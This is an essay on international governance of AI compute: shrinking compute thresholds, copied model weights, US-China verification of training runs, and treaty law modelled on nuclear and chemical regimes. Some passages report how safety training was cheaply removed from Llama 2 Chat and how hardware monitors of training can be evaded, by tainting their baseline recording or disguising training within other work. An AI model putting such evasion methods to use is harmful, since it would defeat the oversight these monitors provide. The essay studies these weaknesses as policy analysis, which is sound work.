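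Other estimates are much higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that worries about extinction from AI, gives a higher figure still in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how quickly later developers match a capability that someone else has already reached.

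Suppose that training a model with a given capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that a law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. The law would then not apply to an equally capable model trained with that amount, which is little more than a third of the threshold.

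| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | Operations needed after three years | Time until the model drops below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Epoch AI, low end | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²³ | 1 year |
| Sixtyfold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The cost falls as well. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million at the cloud prices of the time. A 27-fold saving would cut that to $3.7 million. Epoch AI also finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If rental prices fell to match, the cost after three years would be little more than $1 million.

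The later rows of the table are uncertain because nobody knows whether a sixtyfold rate could last three years. Ho also describes the evidence for all these estimates as poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly full marks on any given test, which leaves few data points for a long trend. Ho reports a criticism that one of his earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast because it assumed that all laboratories were equally good at any one time.

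A simple comparison gives some evidence that the effect is real. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on a broad knowledge test than GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, which was trained with the same amount of compute. From this, Ho calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Threefold therefore looks like a cautious assumption, and the model in the example stays above the threshold for three years only if the gain is near the bottom of Ho's range.

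Kamel (2024) wrote in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target". The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for nuclear material for decades, and its critics want them cut eightfold. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it will fall eightfold in less than two years. If it falls tenfold a year, the same drop will take eleven months.

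### A model can do more if it runs for longer

A finished AI model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each one, whereas a store of plutonium doesn't make a bigger bomb if its owner waits. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Some of that improvement comes from new kinds of training, but it also makes training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

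*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them still base duties on the compute used to train a model, and none on the compute used to run it, which is called inference. Small amounts of extra training can also matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that adapting a finished model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training. It also cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

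This is a stronger objection to training thresholds than to counting chips. Barnett notes that if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, its owner may have to use a large cluster that inspectors already watch. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that heavy users may have to rent from cloud companies, which could check who their customers are. Light use would be harder to detect. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but that only a few can run it. No inspectorate could track every group of chips that small, so Barnett would rather stop a dangerous model at the training stage.

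### Weights can be copied

The comparison with fissile material fails most completely for model weights. A bomb design is also information, and spies and scientists have spread such designs for decades. But as Sastry and colleagues observe, a country with a design still needs the plutonium. Someone who downloads model weights gets the result of the training without supplying the compute. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government may never be able to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

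Safety measures inside the model don't solve this. In 2023 researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. The altered version answered the vast majority of harmful requests, although Meta had invested in safety testing.

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap is a little wider in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at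 six to seven months as of October 2026, when the best open model on its cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These delays are much shorter than those in the worked example. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, someone who wants to train a 10²⁶-operation capability below the threshold has to wait about two years. Someone who downloads a similar model instead may wait only four to seven months and needs no training compute. For anyone worried about misuse by small groups, publication is therefore a more urgent problem than algorithmic progress.

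Governments have some power over the publication of powerful AI models. Before publishing such a model, a company has to train it, usually in a large data centre, so a rule on training could apply to that company. A separate rule could limit what the company releases. Either rule has to take effect before publication, because a release can't be undone.

### What a moving threshold can still do

Defenders of compute governance accept most of these facts. Their best reply relies on a distinction from Sastry and colleagues. Reaching a given capability takes less compute each year, but training frontier models takes more. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, if a leading model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, its successor in three years will take more than 10²⁸. Few companies could afford that, and a regulator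 could identify them by their data centers.

There are exceptions to the trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. The analysis projected that training compute would rise again with GPT-6. In February 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

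Even so, there are reasons to expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead. Some savings depend on someone first training an expensive model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of BERT, the larger model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the compute. Other savings grow with the size of the training run. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

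This helps more when a government fears that a rival state will build AI much stronger than anyone else's, because large stocks of chips are a good guide to who can do that. It helps less when the fear is that a small group will use AI to make a biological weapon. The group only needs a model good enough for that job, and the model is no safer because better ones exist elsewhere.

A single threshold can't deal with both fears for long. On the trends above, a frontier model in three years would use about 3,400 times as much compute as a developer would then need to reproduce today's capability. A threshold near the frontier would miss the smaller model, and lowering it enough to catch that model would bring in more and more small developers. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, then in about eight and a half years a single H100 could, in theory, reproduce today's 10²⁶-operation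 capability with a year of training. At tenfold a year, that point would come in four years. Memory limits would make it harder in practice, but well before then inspectors would have too many chips to watch.

Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that compute rules may delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. That could still be valuable, since two years' warning would give software companies time to fix vulnerabilities, or health authorities time to prepare for new biological threats. Chip controls might even lengthen the delay, because researchers need compute to test new training methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues. Barnett, who works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, thinks they would probably have to restrict some AI research as well as chips to hold back progress for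 more than a few months, perhaps by regularly interviewing researchers. Such restrictions would be a heavy burden in a field where so much of the research is commercial.

Any compute threshold will need frequent revision if it is to last. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the AI Act lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without a full vote of Parliament, which makes revision fairly easy in principle. Revising a treaty would be harder. Baker reports that when the IAEA strengthened its inspections in the 1990s, changes that a majority vote could approve came fairly quickly, while those that each country's legislature had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. A threshold of 10²⁵ written into a treaty's text would probably be out of date before the last member ratified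 it, so the negotiators would do better to let the agency change the number by majority vote.

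## Can inspections reassure rivals without exposing their secrets?

An inspector has to get near chips to count them, and many of the biggest clusters are in the United States and China, which treat each other as military rivals. Nuclear history offers two precedents for such access, and they have less in common than AI proposals tend to assume. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes checks inside a state from checks between states. The IAEA works inside states, where it tries to find out, early enough to matter, whether anyone has diverted a bomb's worth of material from a civilian programme. Arms control works between states. Rivals agree on limits and how to check them, and each judges whether the other has complied. These arrangements vary widely. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a whole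 class of missiles, were extremely intrusive, while the network that detects nuclear tests works entirely from a distance.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, says that nuclear rivals needed to verify the number of warheads and to know whether a device was for a weapon or a power plant. Different people do these two jobs under different agreements, and Panda and McKeon complain that AI writers "flow freely between both". Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal to track the compute that each country uses for military AI, "the way nuclear material gets monitored now". But the IAEA monitors civilian material, so the proposal borrows a method that was not designed to check a rival's arsenal.

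This confusion makes the IAEA's good record look like evidence about a deal between Washington and Beijing. An international official who inspects power stations in a country without nuclear weapons will learn some commercial secrets but little that an enemy could use in a war. In arms control, by contrast, both sides keep weapons, the inspectors may work for the adversary, and an activity can be legal only up to a set limit. A government can also make the opposite mistake and decide not to inspect companies on its own territory because a rival's military computers are hard to inspect.

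### Which of the atomic agency's tools could transfer

The civilian side has the larger toolkit. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI versions of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in its roughly annual evaluations of a state's nuclear programme. For each, Krawec considered how hard it would be to build, whether it needed cooperation between governments, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

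Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material, but several don't. Krawec discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | What it does | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Collects news, research papers, trade announcements and social media posts | Public database of model releases, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Lets states report more than they must, or more often | Developers publish compute use, incidents and test results | Medium |
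| Physical Inventory Listing | Itemises all the nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

Of the three tools, only the inventory is a count of nuclear material. Krawec rates it low because no authority exists that could demand a list of chips from a data-centre operator, not because of physics. Operators could already make such a list, and governments could create the authority if they wanted to.

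The database could start soon because it needs nobody's consent. That also limits what a rival could learn from it, since the rival's intelligence services can already read the news. IAEA analysts use their open-source system as a supplement, spending between five minutes and an hour a day on it to check what states have declared and what inspectors have found. AI has few declarations to check. Developers do publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might persuade them to add more, but they would still choose what to include. A public database would help researchers and regulators, but a government worried about a secret military project would learn very little from it.

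### Why rivals seldom let each other look

Two states in an arms race could often save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of forces at a lower level, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. It has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that the state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who visits a base to count missiles also learns where they are and how well they are guarded, which a rival could use to target them in a war.

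A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely give the other side enough access to convince it. Better instruments help if they reduce the access needed by letting inspectors learn what matters from further away.

Some technologies are easier than others to inspect without exposing secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a satellite can count them. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspection, as do disputes over export controls and biodefence. A big AI cluster falls somewhere in between. It is easy to spot from outside, but the same chips may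 serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Rivals have sometimes been able to check compliance with a narrow measurement that reveals little else. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah. Experts also developed a detector for the INF Treaty that could tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the base. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Checking compliance with a treaty on large training runs would be easier, and a physical measurement might be enough.

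### Three inspections or seven

Even a good instrument leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

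Suppose, for illustration, that 100 suspicious tremors occurred each year and that one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3 per cent chance of catching it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 27 per cent with three visits and 53 per cent with seven. Intelligence about where to look would improve all these figures. Whether a 27 or 53 per cent chance is enough depends on how much harm one undetected test could do, how much a cheat would fear exposure, and how much the inspectors might spy.

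Daley likewise argues that each number in the real negotiation was a political judgement about how much doubt was acceptable. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, so compromising on five might not have produced a treaty. They gave up on the full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

The argument over whether a state could hide a nuclear test went on for years afterwards. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, but nobody was sure how easily a state could dig such a cavity or keep the test from leaking. Opponents of a ban assumed the trick would work well and treated any chance of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects people to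 argue the same way about AI, with some objections exposing real defects in an agreement and others serving mainly to block it.

### A treaty to declare large training runs

To see how these problems would combine, Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, works through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers, and may carry it out only under monitoring. National laws require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and asks for a visit if something looks wrong. The agreement gives each side warning of what the other is doing, but doesn't cap what anyone may build.

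Daley first warns of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. Together, those facts reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

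The second warning is that better analysis also makes spying easier. A series of bland compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use, the reports might also reveal when its next model is due. The inspected state also has to worry about what its rival will extract from stored records with the AI systems available in five years. In terms of the inequality, better analysis reduces *m*, because an inspector needs less access to reach a conclusion, but it also reduces *M*, because any given access gives more away. If *M* falls faster than *m*, better analysis makes agreement harder.

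Daley's third warning is about domestic politics. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley thinks fast progress in AI speeds up both parts of this cycle.

The mechanism is plausible, but it describes tendencies whose strength nobody has measured. The INF inspections were intrusive and still lasted, so the cycle doesn't always run out of control. Daley worries more about the assumption that both countries want to be warned, because the whole case depends on it. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to join, however good the sensors were.

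The proposed remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the relevant fact from everything else it could record, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. An article in Lawfare, which covers national-security law, argues more confidently that the United States and China could check each other without giving up their secrets. Cryptographers have developed ways for one party to run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without showing the data.

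Such a proof would improve on sending human inspectors. But a proof about one computation doesn't show that the owner ran no others, so the inspector still needs independent evidence of what the chips were doing. A proof also can't stop an intelligence service from combining the result with what it already knows. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that the same approach could work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

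### Ten false alarms for one violation

When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that companies declare 1,000 training runs and one breaks the rules. A monitor detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest runs. On average, it will produce 0.9 real alarms and about ten false ones (999 × 0.01), so only about one alarm in twelve will be real.

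| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1% false alarms, 1,000 runs | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| Same test, 10,000 runs | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| One test, 0.1% false alarms, 1,000 runs | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| Two independent tests in turn, 1% each, 1,000 runs | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |

A bank that checks card payments faces the same problem with false alarms, but it can telephone the customer. Between rivals, checking an alarm may mean letting inspectors into a sensitive site. If every alarm gives the other side a right to visit, inspectors will enter about ten innocent sites for each guilty one, and a government that wanted to spy would benefit from an oversensitive monitor. If inspectors ignore most alarms, a government that cheats can hope they will dismiss the alarm it sets off as false. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International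 Agreements About AI Development*, leave open how much access inspectors should get after an alarm and how often they may investigate.

The second row matters because a treaty may have to lower its compute threshold as training gets more efficient. A lower threshold covers more compliant training runs, which produce more false alarms even if nobody new is cheating.

The last row shows the best option, which is to apply a second test only to the runs that the first one flagged. Nearly all the false alarms disappear, but inspectors miss 19 per cent of violations instead of 10. This works only if the tests fail for different reasons. Two sensors that both react to an unusual but legal workload will raise the same false alarm twice. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose six largely independent layers, three technical and three based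 on people. Security features in the chips could log what they do, devices on the network cables could record the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure physical signals such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which are unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons as a power meter.

### What engineers have demonstrated

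The layers based on people could start with fairly little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that inspected parties could probably get around the technical layers until research had made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and Reuel (2025), is more hopeful, concluding that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances, some of them on existing hardware. These judgements are compatible, since a system that needs no speculative advances may still not have been built.

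In the most detailed recent test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) examined whether an outsider could tell from the electric current alone that a chip was doing only what its operator had declared. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work with a small language model. A program learned how the current looked when the model was answering users or the chip was idle, and flagged anything else. Although the program was given no examples of training, it detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden between stretches of declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

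That false-alarm figure is weak evidence because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The program raised no alarms during that half-hour of use, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of six an hour. At one alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would not investigate each alarm, because a large hidden training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once, but the experiment didn't test that prediction or any cluster of chips.

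An alarm also meant only that the chip had done something undeclared. The program reacted just as strongly to ordinary computing unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself.

The method's worst weakness is its reliance on a recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training, in 18 five-second samples, to the 340 samples that set the alarm's sensitivity. The monitor then missed the best-hidden training run completely, and no alarm revealed that anything was wrong. An inspector therefore has to be present when the recording is made and ensure that the operator runs nothing else, which requires the kind of access the sensor was supposed to replace.

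Operators will also adapt to avoid detection. Kimpson describes two earlier studies from 2026 in which programs learned from examples to identify training, with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. In one, detection fell to 43 per cent when the operator mixed a light form of training into other work. In the other, it fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, until an extra test brought it back to at least 98 per cent. Kimpson's own experiment didn't include this disguise.

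Larger trials have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200 chips that records network traffic and reruns some of the computations to check whether the results match. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success. Amodo also describes a test site at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring systems and publishes the results, including the failures. Systems for monitoring whole data centres are still mainly designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. If questions arose later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints.

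All of this applies only to sites that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they pay most attention to monitoring known sites and less to finding hidden ones. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, some of which could still exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within two months. The paper reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not objections based on law, commerce and sovereignty, where rivals would probably disagree most.

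### Does it help to prepare before the politics is ready?

Supporters of this research reply that nuclear agreements also looked impossible until scientists had worked out how to check them. The Center for Humane Technology says that nonproliferation happened largely because of technology. An essay from Uppsala University (2025) argues more modestly that countries should prepare tools for verifying disarmament while politics still blocks their use, just as they build emergency services before a disaster.

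There is good evidence for the modest version. The instruments available in 1963 shaped that year's Partial Test Ban Treaty, which covered only the tests that each side could detect from afar. The Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The treaty their governments had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests came into force only in 1990, after they agreed on new rules for checking compliance.

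The same cases count against the stronger claim. The comprehensive test ban treaty has a working monitoring network but is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. Panda and McKeon accept that missing technology has sometimes held verification back, but they consider politics the main obstacle and expect the same for AI. Even the 1988 experiment may have mattered for reasons other than its instruments. Steiger (2019) reports in *Joint Verification Experiment* that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

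*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* (2026) argues that the most elaborate mechanisms can wait until after an interim deal, because governments won't trust new devices immediately and a deal would bring far more money for research. That may be right for cryptographic proofs, but it is less convincing for basic sensors, because an interim deal would need some way to check compliance from the start. Kimpson's experiment also shows that a monitor can fail without anyone noticing. Such faults take time to find, and it is safer to find them before two governments rely on the monitors.

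At their summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes these as confidence-building measures because they are voluntary and include no verification or enforcement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Researchers have already started. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries could develop mechanisms that both would trust, and acknowledges that existing mechanisms vary in maturity.

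Daley suggests beginning with parallel or unofficial tests in short cycles, because an agreement on AI can't take two decades, as the test ban did. Both countries could try to cheat the same sensors on a computing cluster that holds no secrets, then compare how much cheating the sensors caught and how much information leaked. The tests would pose little risk to either country and would give negotiators measured error rates to discuss, which their counterparts in 1963 mostly lacked.

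## Can treaties between states govern what companies build?

States have used treaties to control private business for decades, in industries from nuclear fuel to air travel, and the method is much the same each time. This precedent matters for AI because companies own most of the large clusters, and a monitor can watch a data centre only if somebody makes the owner install it. Critics often cite this private ownership as a reason to doubt that any treaty could control AI, since the Nonproliferation Treaty places duties only on states.

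### How a treaty reaches a company

Suppose a treaty requires developers to test every model above some compute threshold before they release it. At first this binds no company. A government has to consent to the treaty, which in the United States normally takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Legislators then pass a law that turns the government's promise into a duty for companies, with penalties. A regulator issues licences or collects declarations, and inspectors check them, sometimes with colleagues from an international agency. If a company breaks the rule, its government punishes it. If the government does nothing, the other members can accuse it of breaking the treaty.

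The last step depends on the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state must answer for a wrong. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for its officials and for anyone acting on its instructions or under its control. It isn't normally responsible for a private company, but it can be at fault for failing to control one. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington state. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded the United States $78,000 and set limits on how the smelter could operate.

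How closely a state must control its companies depends on how a treaty words the duty. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a pulp mill that a Finnish company had built on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared with Argentina. The court held that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance, on private as well as public operators. It found no breach of that duty, though Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly. So a careful government doesn't necessarily break a treaty when one of its companies causes harm. If an AI treaty used the same standard, a company could break a good law by publishing a dangerous model, and no state would be in breach of the treaty.

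Negotiators can write a stricter rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for everything their companies do in space and requires states to authorise and continually supervise those activities. Under a 1972 convention, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. A launching state is any state that launches an object, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or facility, so one rocket can have several launching states, each liable for the whole amount. AI projects can also cross borders. A company might have its headquarters in California, train a model in the Gulf and publish it from a server in Europe. A treaty could likewise hold both the company's home state and the state with the data centre responsible, so that neither could avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

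### What private ownership changes

The law therefore gives governments a way to apply treaties to companies. It is less clear whether they know enough to use it, or want to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting in Washington of more than 60 specialists in nuclear policy, national security and AI. Participants repeatedly observed that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules. Some also objected to the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, because the American government is not the main builder of AI systems and can't manage them through central secrecy or direct control.

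Nuclear regulators started from a much stronger position than AI regulators. The American government built the first reactors and bombs, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a monopoly on fissile material. Private companies could not own reactors until a new act in 1954, or the fuel until 1964. By the time the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature, the government had more than 20 years' experience of the technology and licensed every company that used it. With AI, companies gained the experience first, so a government that wants to regulate has to learn from them or hire away their staff. Panda, in a paper for the Washington meeting, adds that states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while private firms are central to making and distributing compute.

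Governments may also prefer not to bind their companies. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but that these goals conflict. A strict treaty would help calm the public, but officials may fear it would threaten the other two goals. Several bills in Congress would create a federal regulator for frontier AI, but none is law. Until one passes, company heads, whose power Gibbons compares with a president's, will make many of the decisions that a treaty would be meant to control.

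The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, applies its principles directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each member declares whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Members may also exclude national-security work. The negotiators left it optional to bind private companies to the principles, even though they knew how to do so, since many of the same governments had already bound companies in this way for chemicals.

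LaRoche and Panda (2026) press the objection further in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* and in an essay for Foreign Affairs. Both are nuclear-policy fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They see no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and then improve. This matters for treaties because they take time to enforce. Nuclear inspectors time their visits to catch a theft before anyone can finish a bomb, but someone who downloads a published model can use it the same day. By the time other states complain and the responsible government replies, it will be too late for a penalty on the company to prevent that use.

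Export controls won't do much to fill the gap. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that such controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work at the right chokepoints. An AI treaty, like any national rule on publication, would have to take effect before a model is released.

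LaRoche and Panda also argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, and should come first. They say the same was true of nuclear weapons. There is a good legal reason to agree, since a treaty binds companies only through domestic law. A government with no regulator also has little to offer in negotiations except a promise. But the order is less strict than they suggest, because treaties sometimes cause governments to pass the domestic laws. The clearest example comes from the chemical industry.

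### Inspectors in commercial nuclear plants

Private companies already run many of the plants that the IAEA inspects. Japan's electricity companies own reactors, and two German utilities own a third of Urenco, a large uranium enrichment company whose other owners are the British and Dutch governments. The IAEA makes its agreement with the state, and the state requires each operator to measure its material, keep accounts and admit inspectors. The United States government accepts safeguards voluntarily, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require any licensed company whose plant the IAEA selects to comply with them and admit inspectors.

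Nuclear companies worried about protecting their secrets, as AI developers do today. The standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s requires the IAEA to avoid undue interference in a plant's work and to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Enrichment was the hardest case, because seeing the centrifuges could reveal a valuable design. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology reached a compromise with the IAEA. Inspectors would do most of their measuring outside the centrifuge halls, but could enter them at short notice a limited number of times a year. This kept most of the design secret, while the short-notice visits made it risky for a company to rearrange the pipes to produce weapon-grade uranium.

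Western Europe went further and bound companies directly. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created a nuclear authority for six countries, and its inspectors now work for the European Commission. The Commission can warn a company, take away its nuclear material or put it under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration for breaking the safeguards rules. A treaty can therefore let an international body punish a company without going through its government. But Euratom's members were close allies building a common market, and few other groups of states have accepted anything similar.

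These arrangements work because the operators are few, need a licence anyway and can't easily move. They also need foreign fuel and equipment, which suppliers will sell only under safeguards. The same is broadly true of companies that own very large data centres, but it was never true of the smaller firms that make nuclear parts. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. The network he later built bought from workshops in several countries, including a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Safeguards on declared plants did not stop this. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep private actors from acquiring or spreading nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution filled a legal gap, but governments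 differ greatly in how well they enforce it.

### Inspectors in chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test, because the chemical industry is private, international and almost entirely harmless. The convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Each member must apply the ban on chemical weapons to everyone in its territory and to its nationals abroad, and set up a national authority to deal with companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, sends inspectors.

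The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. Whether a company has to report and admit inspectors depends on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and the convention allows only tiny amounts. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. A plant must declare it above one tonne a year and can be inspected above ten. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics. Plants must declare these above 30 tonnes a year and can be inspected above 200. Large makers of other organic chemicals also have to declare their plants, since some could switch production quickly.

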